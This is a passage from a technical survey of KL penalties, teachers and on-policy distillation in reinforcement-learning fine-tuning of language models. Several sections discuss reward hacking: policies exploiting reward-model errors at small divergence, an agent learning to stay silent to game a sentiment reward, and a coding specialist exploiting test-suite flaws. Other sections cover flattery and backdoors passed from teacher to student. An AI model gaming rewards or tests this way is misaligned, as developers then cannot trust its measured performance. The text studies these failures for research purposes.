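If a policy's divergence from the teacher is small, most of its responses will resemble the teacher's, but its average reward may still be different. A policy can match the teacher 99% of the time and earn nearly all its reward from the other 1%.

Suppose ordinary responses score 0, and the teacher very occasionally writes a string that the reward model mistakenly gives an enormous score. In each row of the table, the policy writes such a string just often enough to raise its average reward by 10, and otherwise behaves like the teacher.

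| Mistaken score | Teacher's probability | Policy's probability | KL, in nats | KL if the teacher's probability were $e^{-\text{score}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

In the fourth column, the divergence needed for the same gain falls towards zero because a tenfold higher score is only a thousand times rarer under the teacher. The policy can produce that score a tenth as often and get the same gain with much less divergence. In the last column, high scores become rare exponentially fast, and the gain of 10 always requires a divergence of about 10 nats.

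*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result that if the teacher's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the teacher. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. When the tail consists of reward-model errors and true quality is not heavy-tailed, such a policy can earn a very high reward while its text is no better than the teacher's.

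The theorem shows that these policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. With the penalty weight fixed at $\beta=0.1$, the best policy in the example would write the string that scores 1,000 almost every time, because the penalty for the full divergence of 20.7 nats is only 2.07. Developers would notice that at once. A subtler policy is more likely when developers hold the divergence at a target value, as Ziegler and colleagues did, because the policy then has to get as much reward as possible from a limited divergence.

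Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B, scores highly. The best sequence they found was so improbable under Llama 2's chat model that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from that model, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find something worse, but these measurements give no evidence that the problem affects ordinary reward models.

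Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the problem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a divergence of $K$ nats can raise the average reward by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, so 0.0024 nats can add no more than 0.035. Verifiable rewards of 0 or 1 are already limited this way. Kwa and colleagues warn that a limit can do harm where real outcomes have heavy tails, as in share trading, because the agent then has no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

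Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that the quality of the penalised optimum becomes arbitrarily high as the penalty weakens if errors are light-tailed and also independent of quality. An example adapted from theirs shows why independence matters. Suppose quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the reward model's errors have standard deviation 2 for ordinary responses, those with quality between −1 and 1, but it scores all others exactly. Choosing responses with ever higher rewards then selects ordinary ones with large errors, whose quality never exceeds 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

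### Other ways to measure distance

If KL charges too little for a rare response, a different divergence could charge more. The chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1,$$

grows with the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. For the four rows of the table it is about 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million, so it rises where KL falls. It also limits how much reward any policy can gain:

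$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\le\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r)}.$$

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and needs only a finite variance, which many heavy-tailed distributions have. In the second row, the variance of the teacher's rewards is 0.001 and the bound on the gain is 10, which is exactly what the policy achieves.

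*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites chi-squared preference optimisation, a proposed method that uses this divergence and aims to align a model without over-optimising it. But the divergence penalises rare responses just as heavily when they deserve their reward. Raising the probability of a correct solution from one in a million to 50% gives a KL divergence of 6.2 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 250,000. A penalty strong enough to block the exploit in the example would also block much of what reinforcement learning can discover.

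Total variation, which measures how much probability has moved, errs in the other direction. A limit of 1% on it would allow every policy in the table except the first, and even a response that the teacher never writes, for which the KL divergence is infinite. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that under such a limit the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward. KL is therefore clearly better if developers fear reward maximisation.

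### Teachers that are uncertain imitators

Cohen and colleagues' objection to KL applies even when rewards are bounded. The teacher only predicts what people would write, although people trust it because it imitates them. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor has to spread its probability over many possibilities, including things no person would do. A policy can choose among them by reward.

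Unlike ordinary distances, divergences can be small at each of two steps and infinite overall. Suppose people never take some action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5%. The divergence from people to the imitator is only 0.005 nats, and the divergence from a policy that copies the imitator exactly to the imitator is 0. But the divergence from the policy to people is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes that action.

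Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of its data, with more weight on shorter programs. For each program that predicts the trusted people's behaviour, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some event first occurs, then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. Both programs fit the data from before the event equally well. If the extra instructions take $\Delta$ bits, the longer program gets about $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the shorter one. A policy can therefore wait for the event and then maximise reward at a total divergence from the imitator of about $\Delta\ln 2$ nats. For 30 bits this is about 21 nats, however long the policy runs afterwards.

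More training data hardly helps. Some of the simplest events that had never happened before will occur in the new data, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows extremely slowly. The theorem assumes that the policy is capable enough to find the strategy, and it matters for safety only if achieving nearly maximal reward is harmful.

They looked for a milder version of this effect in a real model. The base model, Mixtral, was both the starting point and the KL reference. An agent trained with PPO wrote a schoolteacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent's network limited the total divergence to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token episode.

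With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty line tended to draw an empty reply, which the sentiment model scored as neutral (0.5 out of 1), and short turns left room for more turns. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns, after which Mixtral also assigned high probability to silence. With 10 nats, the agent did this less reliably. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's transcripts above the agent's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20 nats.

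This reward was bounded, so the failure doesn't depend on heavy tails. A low average divergence per token can also be misleading. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the episodes and kept the total budget fixed, the divergence per token fell, but silence was as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with one of 20. In an agent task of 20,000 tokens, 0.001 nats per token adds up to 20 nats.

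The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was simple and easy to sustain, but Mixtral is not an ideal imitator and the agent did nothing dangerous. The result is good evidence that a policy can exploit a simple pattern with little penalty, but only weak evidence about what a far more capable policy would do.

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping KL and changing the teacher. Their "pessimistic" imitator keeps a set of plausible explanations of the data and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 2%, 0.1% and 0, the imitator gives it 0, and no policy at a finite KL divergence from the imitator can take it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true explanation is in the set, a policy is at least as close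 to the trusted people as it is to this imitator. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model, and one that is too cautious would ask for help constantly.

### Retained abilities

Fine-tuning on a new task often damages abilities that the training doesn't exercise, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes much less of it than supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried many settings for each method and measured accuracy on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks. At equal accuracy on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO) kept nearly all their earlier performance, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning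 lost much of it.

The divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task's prompts, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image classifier, which Shenfeld and colleagues could train to convergence, it explained 96%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. When they trained the classifier on labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible at full accuracy, it forgot less than with reinforcement learning. This is evidence that forgetting depends on closeness to the starting model rather than on the training method itself.

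Reinforcement learning stays close to the original model because it learns from the model's own responses. On the earlier problem with a 10% success rate, a policy can learn to succeed every time while diverging from the original model by only 2.30 nats. Supervised fine-tuning on one solution that the model would write once in a thousand attempts moves the policy 6.9 nats away. A further comparison on the chemistry questions supports this explanation. An on-policy method that learned only from correct responses behaved like GRPO, while a method that learned from other models' mistakes behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

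None of these reinforcement-learning runs used a KL penalty, so the study doesn't test whether a penalty reduces forgetting further. It is strong evidence that divergence and forgetting are correlated. Forward KL predicted forgetting best, although the usual reverse KL was nearly as good in the classifier, at 93%. On this evidence, it is plausible that the teacher protects old abilities, and also that on-policy training already provides most of the protection. The mechanism and the behaviour of much larger models are unclear.

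*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) is more critical of the standard penalty. It reports that training with verifiable rewards often makes models forget skills and succeed less often when allowed many attempts, even as they improve on a single attempt. It argues that researchers have neglected other f-divergences as a remedy for both problems. The f-divergence family includes KL in both directions and chi-squared.

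### Varied answers

As the closed form showed, the optimal policy under a weak penalty can be almost as narrow as the one under no penalty, so a narrow policy may be a sign that training worked. In tests by GX-Chen and colleagues, their remedy, the extra reward for good answers that the teacher rarely gives, increased variety without loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

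Many papers instead attribute the collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) says the reverse KL causes it and calls the forward KL the ideal solution. This forward KL is measured from the optimal distribution to the policy, so it is different from a forward KL penalty towards the teacher. If the optimal distribution is narrow, matching it in either direction can't make the policy varied.

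Replacing the penalty with a forward KL towards the teacher doesn't prevent the collapse either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) considers groups of responses that each follow one strategy. If the best strategy earns at least $\Delta$ more than any other and the teacher uses it with probability $\nu$, all the other strategies together have a probability of at most

$$\frac{\beta(1-\nu)}{\Delta}$$

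under the optimal policy. With $\beta=0.001$, a reward gap of 0.1 and a teacher that uses the best strategy 10% of the time, the others keep at most 0.9%. That is far more than the reverse KL would leave them, but few users would ever see it.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. A KL penalty only counteracts the effect of that goal, and developers have to tune it carefully. The paper instead divides each reward by the policy's probability of that outcome, which leads to a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9 would then appear 53% and 47% of the time, and the penalty would no longer be needed to prevent collapse. Proportional sampling is a drawback where quality matters more than variety, because the policy keeps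 giving the worse answer.

The updates can also remove variety. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) reports that hidden states for different texts are often similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another. When an update to the policy head makes a token more likely after one text, it therefore tends to make the same token more likely after others. Tomihari argues that rewarding sampled tokens, which are mostly ones the model already favours, makes the model steadily more confident.

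This can't be the whole explanation. A reward that is the same for every token cancels out on average, as a baseline does, so the effect needs either sampling noise or rewards that favour common tokens. If the objective causes the narrowing, a trained policy should be about as varied as the closed form allows, as in GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations. If the updates cause it, the policy should be less varied than that, and a stronger pull towards the teacher would counteract the narrowing without removing its cause.

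## Resetting, removing or replacing the teacher

A fixed teacher limits how far a policy can move over an entire training run. When a program can check the reward, this limit offers little protection and mainly restricts what the policy can learn. Some developers have therefore dropped the teacher, and others update it during training. A third approach is to choose a teacher that is better than the policy and train the policy to match it, which makes the penalty the main objective.

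### Why a fixed teacher holds back long training

Once training reaches the best policy under the penalty, further steps don't improve it. In the earlier problem, which the teacher solves 10% of the time, a $\beta$ of 0.5 limits the policy's success rate to 45%, however long training lasts. A smaller $\beta$ raises this limit, but the penalty still adds up over the tokens of a long response.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, trained small models on mathematics with several values of $\beta$. A lower $\beta$ made training steadier and gave higher accuracy on a test of 500 competition problems. Their teacher was a sharpened version of the starting model, which gives the starting model's most likely responses even more probability. Some of the lower accuracy and less steady training at high $\beta$ may therefore come from the sharpening rather than the penalty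 itself.

### Training with beta at zero

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have gradually dropped the penalty since *DAPO* (2025). *DAPO*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may move far from its starting point. This argument is incomplete. The penalty would hold such a model back, but whether that is a mistake depends on how far developers can trust the reward.

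*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) states that a checkable reward, unlike a learned one, doesn't require the policy to stay near familiar text. DAPO uses a checkable reward of 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and −1 otherwise.

DAPO raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on AIME 2024 to 50%, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. The paper reports the gain from each of five changes, added one at a time, but removing the penalty was not one of them, so how much the removal contributed is unknown.

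*Magistral* (2025), the technical report on Mistral's first reasoning model, gives two reasons for removing the penalty. The policy moves far from the teacher under GRPO even with the penalty, so a second model isn't worth the memory it uses, and the penalty mainly hinders training. These reasons are consistent only if the penalty is strong enough to slow the policy but too weak to keep it close to the teacher. Mistral also tried using a moving average of the policy's weights as the teacher, but found it simpler to control randomness through PPO's upper clipping limit.

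Khatri and colleagues left the penalty out of their starting recipe because other large training runs had done so, and they did not go on to test that choice. Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours. Its pass rate closely followed a curve fitted to the first half of the run. GLM-5's developers also removed the penalty from their reasoning stage, to speed up improvement.

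These runs show that long training can be stable and effective without a teacher, but none was compared with a run that used a weak penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty would have made the models worse. The controlled experiments by Shah and colleagues, described earlier, gave mixed results.

### The case for keeping a penalty

*APO* (2025) directly compares training with and without the penalty for models that process images as well as text. On a visual mathematics benchmark, the model without the penalty was ahead at most training steps, but its accuracy later began to fall while the penalised model's continued to rise. The penalised model was also consistently better on general benchmarks. The paper attributes the late decline to forgetting, which would explain why short experiments favour removing the penalty.

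Mistral's results are more reassuring. Training without a penalty raised the larger Magistral model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 26.8% to 73.6%. Its score on an internal test of function calling went from 87.2 to 87.4, and on instruction following from 86.8 to 87.4. It also gained 12 points on a difficult test of reasoning about images, although the training data contained only text. There is no penalised run for comparison, but these tests show no loss that a teacher could have prevented. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models already forget little in on-policy training.

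Other kinds of drift don't show up in such scores. In Mistral's early experiments, responses often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, because a correct answer earned the same reward in any mixture of languages. Mistral solved this by adding 0.1 to the reward when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in one language. A strong enough penalty for diverging from a teacher would have discouraged the mixing even if nobody had noticed it. Without a teacher, developers have to notice each unwanted change and write a reward that discourages it.

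Some evidence for "the KL penalty" comes from experiments without a frozen teacher. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained networks from scratch and penalized divergence from the policy that had generated the current batch. With a single reward at the end, GRPO collapsed when $\beta$ was 0 but not when it was 0.04. This shows that it helps to limit how much each round of updates changes the policy, which clipping also does, but it isn't evidence for or against using a frozen teacher.

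### Relaxing the penalty where the teacher is unsure

Removing the penalty everywhere may be unnecessary if only a few tokens have to change. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied this in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* with an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They trained it to add numbers up to a certain length, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add slightly longer ones.

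Most of the written steps were the same as before. The errors clustered at a few "critical tokens", where the model had to copy or process the extra digit and tended to treat the number as if it were shorter. A mistake there always led to a wrong answer. The pretrained model was also less certain at these tokens than elsewhere, so its uncertainty can help locate them.

They therefore multiply the penalty at each token by a measure of the teacher's certainty,

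$$\left(\frac{H_{\max}-H(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t))}{H_{\max}}\right)^{k},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the teacher's distribution, $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy possible with that vocabulary, and $k$ sets how sharply the penalty falls. In the three-token example, the teacher's probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 have an entropy of 0.83, and the maximum is 1.10. With $k=1$, the penalty falls to 24% of its usual strength. For a teacher that gives one token 98% and the others 1% each, it stays at 90%.

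The weighted penalty clearly outperformed the ordinary one when a model pretrained on numbers of up to seven digits was then trained on eight-digit numbers. Under the ordinary penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens rose and then often fell back to its initial level, whereas the weighted penalty let the policy keep what it had learned.

The weighting can't help where the teacher is confidently wrong, as Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge. It also needs adjusting for ordinary language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 50/50 choice between two tokens has only 6% of the maximum entropy, so halving the penalty there requires a $k$ of about 10. No test on a modern model has yet shown whether the tokens that matter in long reasoning are also the ones where the teacher is unsure.

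### Using the frozen model as an editor

Ma and colleagues keep the frozen model but use it to correct the policy's responses. After the policy writes a response, the frozen model receives the prompt, the response and, for code tasks, the reward. It is instructed to repeat a correct response word for word and to make only small corrections to a faulty one. If the corrected version earns a higher reward, the policy trains on it as in supervised fine-tuning. If not, the software discards it.

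Unlike a KL penalty, the editor affects the policy only when it can improve a response. This happens less often as the policy gets better, and late in training the editor improved fewer than 10% of responses.

In PPO experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue and programming, the policy stopped moving early under the ordinary penalty and its reward levelled off. With no constraint, the reward rose and then collapsed, while with the editor it kept rising. The collapse is weak evidence about unpenalised training in general, because Ma and colleagues had deliberately raised the learning rate until even PPO with a default penalty began to fail, then tuned the penalty to restore stability.

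The paper also compares the editor with DAPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for code. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 25.2% before training, 29.3% with DAPO and 33.0% with the editor. The 30.8% relative gain that the paper highlights is over the model before training, and the lead over DAPO is 3.7 percentage points. The settings list a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the DAPO baseline, although DAPO normally has no KL penalty, so part of the lead may come from removing the penalty. Training with the editor took 48% longer because the editor also has to generate text.

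### Refreshing the teacher

Developers can also keep the ordinary penalty and replace the teacher from time to time with a copy of the current policy. *Beyond the Last Loop* derives what this does if the policy reaches its optimum before every replacement. Call the original teacher $\pi_0$. The first phase of training ends at

$$\pi_1(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

This policy becomes the teacher for the second phase, which ends at

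$$\pi_2(y)\propto\pi_1(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{2r(y)/\beta}.$$

Each further phase multiplies by the same factor again. After $m$ refreshes there have been $m+1$ phases, and the result is

$$\pi_{m+1}(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{(m+1)r(y)/\beta}=\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\beta/(m+1))}.$$

This is the best policy for the original teacher with $\beta/(m+1)$ in place of $\beta$. For the problem with a 10% success rate and $\beta=0.5$, the success rates match those given earlier for a penalty towards the previous round's policy. The table also lists the equivalent $\beta$ and the divergences.

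| Refreshes | Equivalent β with the original teacher | Success rate | KL from the current teacher, in nats | KL from the original teacher, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 86% | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 98% | 0.09 | 2.15 |

In theory, then, refreshing the teacher leads to the same policy as a weaker penalty. Its practical advantage is that each phase keeps the full penalty, so the policy moves in smaller, better-controlled steps. The drawback, shown in the last two columns, is that by the third phase the penalty measures only 0.09 nats, although the policy is 2.15 nats from where it began. If the reward is a learned model with errors, enough refreshes remove the protection the teacher was meant to provide. To measure the total drift, developers have to keep the original model and compare the policy with it separately.

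ProRL (2025), a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, keeps the penalty and periodically resets the teacher to a recent copy of the policy. Ma and colleagues cite it as evidence that a penalty can help balance exploration against the use of what the policy already knows. Khatri and colleagues trained without a penalty for 3.5 times as long as ProRL, so long training doesn't always require a refreshed teacher. DeepSeek also kept a penalty for DeepSeek-R1, and replaced the teacher with the latest policy every 400 steps. A run of 8,000 steps on that schedule would have 20 phases. If each phase converged, the final policy would be the same as if the first teacher had stayed fixed and $\beta$ had been a twentieth of its nominal value. Phases of a few hundred steps are unlikely to converge, so the resets probably loosen the penalty by less than that.

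### A teacher extrapolated from the model's own loops

A plain refresh gives the policy no new information, since the new teacher is the policy itself. *Beyond the Last Loop* proposes ELGO, a method whose teacher is slightly better than the policy. ELGO applies to looped language models, which pass each token through the same layers several times. The experiments use Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, which passes each token through its 24 layers four times. The policy head can turn the hidden state after any loop into token probabilities, and the model normally uses those from the last loop.

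ELGO's teacher continues the change between the first loop and the last:

$$\log\pi_T=(1+w)\log P_4-w\log P_1+\text{constant},$$

where $P_1$ and $P_4$ are the probabilities after the first and fourth loops, $w$ is 0.5, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the first loop gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the last gives 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13. The second token has been gaining on the first. The teacher's probabilities are 0.38, 0.48 and 0.14, so the second token is now in front.

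In earlier work, sampling from such an extrapolated distribution raised the same model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.8% to 59.2% without any training. ELGO trains the model to produce the extrapolated distribution directly. Its loss is the GRPO loss plus 0.01 times an estimate of the divergence from the teacher. The divergence term gives every token its own signal, even when all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward and GRPO alone would provide none.

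The timing of refreshes matters more here than with an ordinary teacher. If the software rebuilt the teacher as soon as the policy had matched it, and the first loop stayed the same, each round would multiply the difference between the loops by 1.5, making it 58 times as large after ten rounds. If the teacher never changed, the policy would soon match it, and the extra term would then only hold the policy in place. ELGO checks every five steps and replaces the frozen copy only if the estimated divergence has averaged less than 0.02 per token.

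The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after 100 training steps.

| Method | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.15% | 45.42% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 62.32% | 45.00% |
| Self-distillation from a copy with the solution | 61.77% | 44.58% |
| ELGO | 64.20% | 48.33% |

ELGO was also the best of these methods on each benchmark. But the result comes from one seed of one small model, and ELGO's lead over GRPO on AIME 2024 equals one problem out of 30. No run kept the teacher fixed, so we can't tell how much the refreshes contributed. ELGO gained 2.9 points over the starting model on AIME 2024, well below the 8.3 points gained by extrapolating at generation time. The two tests used different settings, but the comparison suggests that 100 steps may have achieved only part of the possible improvement.

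### From penalty to target

ELGO's teacher both restrains the policy and gives it a better target. On-policy distillation keeps only the second role. Setting the reward to zero everywhere turns the usual objective of reward minus penalty into distillation, because only the divergence remains and the best policy is the teacher itself. Letting $\beta$ grow without limit has the same effect. The divergence moves the policy towards the teacher only if the teacher differs from the starting model, since otherwise the policy is at the optimum before training begins.

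Suppose a student solves a problem 10% of the time and its teacher 60%. Distillation alone can bring the student to 60%. Keeping the reward raises the optimum to 80% at $\beta=1$ and 92% at $\beta=0.5$. The student's initial 10% affects how long training takes but not these figures, because the starting model no longer appears in the objective. For the same reason, the objective helps preserve the student's original behavior only if the teacher shares it.

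A simple implementation reuses the software for reinforcement learning and replaces the advantage with

$$\hat A_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

If the teacher assigns the original probabilities in the three-token example and the student assigns the updated ones, the advantages are 0.61 for the first token, −0.81 for the second and 0.03 for the third. Each token has its own advantage, so a 500-token response yields 500 separate signals instead of one final score, without a value head or a group of responses. Like the token-level penalties described earlier, this shortcut leaves out how each token affects later disagreement between the teacher and student.

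### Distillation between training stages: GLM-5

GLM-5 went through reinforcement learning in stages, first for reasoning, then for agent tasks, then for general conversation. Later stages gradually eroded skills learned in earlier ones. A penalty for diverging from the starting model could not have restored those skills, because the starting model did not yet have them.

Its developers therefore ended with a distillation stage to recover those skills quickly. The final models from earlier stages, including supervised fine-tuning, served as teachers. Each teacher's prompts came from its own training data, and the advantage was the log-ratio above. The reasoning stage had sampled 32 responses per prompt to estimate a baseline, but the distillation stage needed only one, so the developers could use batches of 1,024 different prompts.

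The same model learned to reason without a teacher. Several teachers were then used to restore what reinforcement learning had added and later damaged.

### Merging specialists: DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training pipeline much like that of DeepSeek-V3.2, except that on-policy distillation replaces the stage in which one model learned from a mixture of rewards. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, each through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. It also trained separate models for different amounts of reasoning effort, each with its own length penalty and context limit.

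More than ten of these specialists then taught a single student, which minimised

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}),$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The student wrote the responses, and the specialists supplied token probabilities for them. DeepSeek reports that this largely avoids the loss of performance that often follows from averaging specialists' weights or training on mixed rewards.

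Each specialist should teach on prompts in its own area. If several taught the student on the same text, with weights that add up to 1, the best student's probabilities would be proportional to the weighted geometric mean of theirs. Suppose two equally weighted specialists give a token probabilities of 90% and 1%, and there is only one other token. The student then gives the first token 23%, well below the ordinary average of 45.5%. A specialist with no competence in an area could therefore make the student much less likely to choose good tokens there. DeepSeek intends the student to learn from the mathematics specialist on mathematics and from the coding specialist on code.

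DeepSeek computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary, whereas GLM-5's developers used only the sampled token's log-ratio. DeepSeek found that the sampled-token method gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable. GLM-5's developers report using it successfully, but their teachers were earlier versions of the same model and may have disagreed with the student less than DeepSeek's did.

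Other developers have adopted similar designs. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 alongside DeepSeek-V4. MiMo-V2-Flash can add the ordinary reward-based advantage to the teachers' signal. In the idealised calculation above, this addition allows a student to surpass its teacher.

### Self-distillation from a copy with the solution

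In on-policy self-distillation, the same model serves as both the student and a stronger teacher. The teacher is the starting model with the reference solution added to its prompt, while the student works without the solution. The student writes a response, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's.

In *Beyond the Last Loop*'s comparison, this improved the average by 0.62 points, about half of GRPO's gain, and lowered accuracy on two of the five benchmarks. A likely reason is that a model given the solution predicts different text from one that has to find it. For example, the model given the solution may assign high probability to a key step before anything in the response justifies it. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) describes the resulting fault as a shortcut, in which the student learns superficial links between the teacher's extra information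 and the final output instead of the reasoning.

Giving the teacher access to the solution changes the student's target, so the student learns to copy any effect the solution has on the teacher's wording. A critic with the same access avoids this problem at $\lambda=1$ because it affects only the baseline.

*Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* replaces the solution in the teacher's prompt with a list of safety principles, which apply to many prompts and offer fewer shortcuts. But given these principles, the teacher wrote short, cautious and much less varied responses, and a student trained on them would learn to be cautious as well as safe. The method therefore adjusts the teacher by supervised fine-tuning before distillation.

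### When the teacher is itself a product of reinforcement learning

The original argument for a teacher assumed it was trained before the reward could distort it. A refreshed teacher or a specialist doesn't meet that condition, so the penalty does less to discourage distortions the teacher has already learned. In the earlier example of a teacher that flatters the user in 1% of its answers, a policy that always flatters incurs a penalty of 0.46 at $\beta=0.1$. If reinforcement learning has raised the rate to 50% by the time of a refresh, the penalty for the same policy falls to 0.07.

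In distillation, the teacher's faults become part of the target. Little research directly examines how this affects safety when the teacher was trained with reinforcement learning, but related experiments show that both faults and good behaviour can pass to the student. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ranked a student's initial responses by the average advantage the teacher gave them. In one setting, the highest-ranked responses were also the most often correct. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the pattern reversed. The teacher gave high advantages to pathological responses that were rare at first, and distillation made them common. Two larger Qwen3 teachers led to a similar failure, so a more capable teacher is not necessarily safer.

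Mittal and colleagues found a related problem when they trained models to write the responses that were most probable under the starting model. Longer texts have lower total probability, so this favours short responses. One 3-billion-parameter model reached 63.5% on the 500 competition problems, then fell to 19.6% by the end of training. High probability under a teacher is therefore a poor measure of quality, even when the teacher writes good answers.

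A student can also inherit good behaviour from its teacher. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), the teacher was a model with safety built into its pretraining, and the student was an ordinary model of the same size. On-policy distillation made the student nearly as resistant to attacks as the teacher, and the student kept most of its usefulness. Training on text written by the teacher worked less well, and could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training would. Because this teacher's safety came from pretraining, the result can't show whether safety learned through rewards would transfer as well. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026), Luo, Qi and colleagues found that a student can also inherit hidden flaws from a teacher that appears safe.

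One safeguard is to check the teacher's signal against an outside reward. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) adds up the teacher's signal over each response and drops the response if the total contradicts the outcome, for example if the teacher favours a wrong answer. The check works with a single response per prompt. It is weakest when the teacher is a specialist trained by reinforcement learning. If a coding specialist has learned to exploit flaws in the test suite and the filter relies on the same tests, both the teacher's signal and the reward will favour the exploit, so the filter will keep it.
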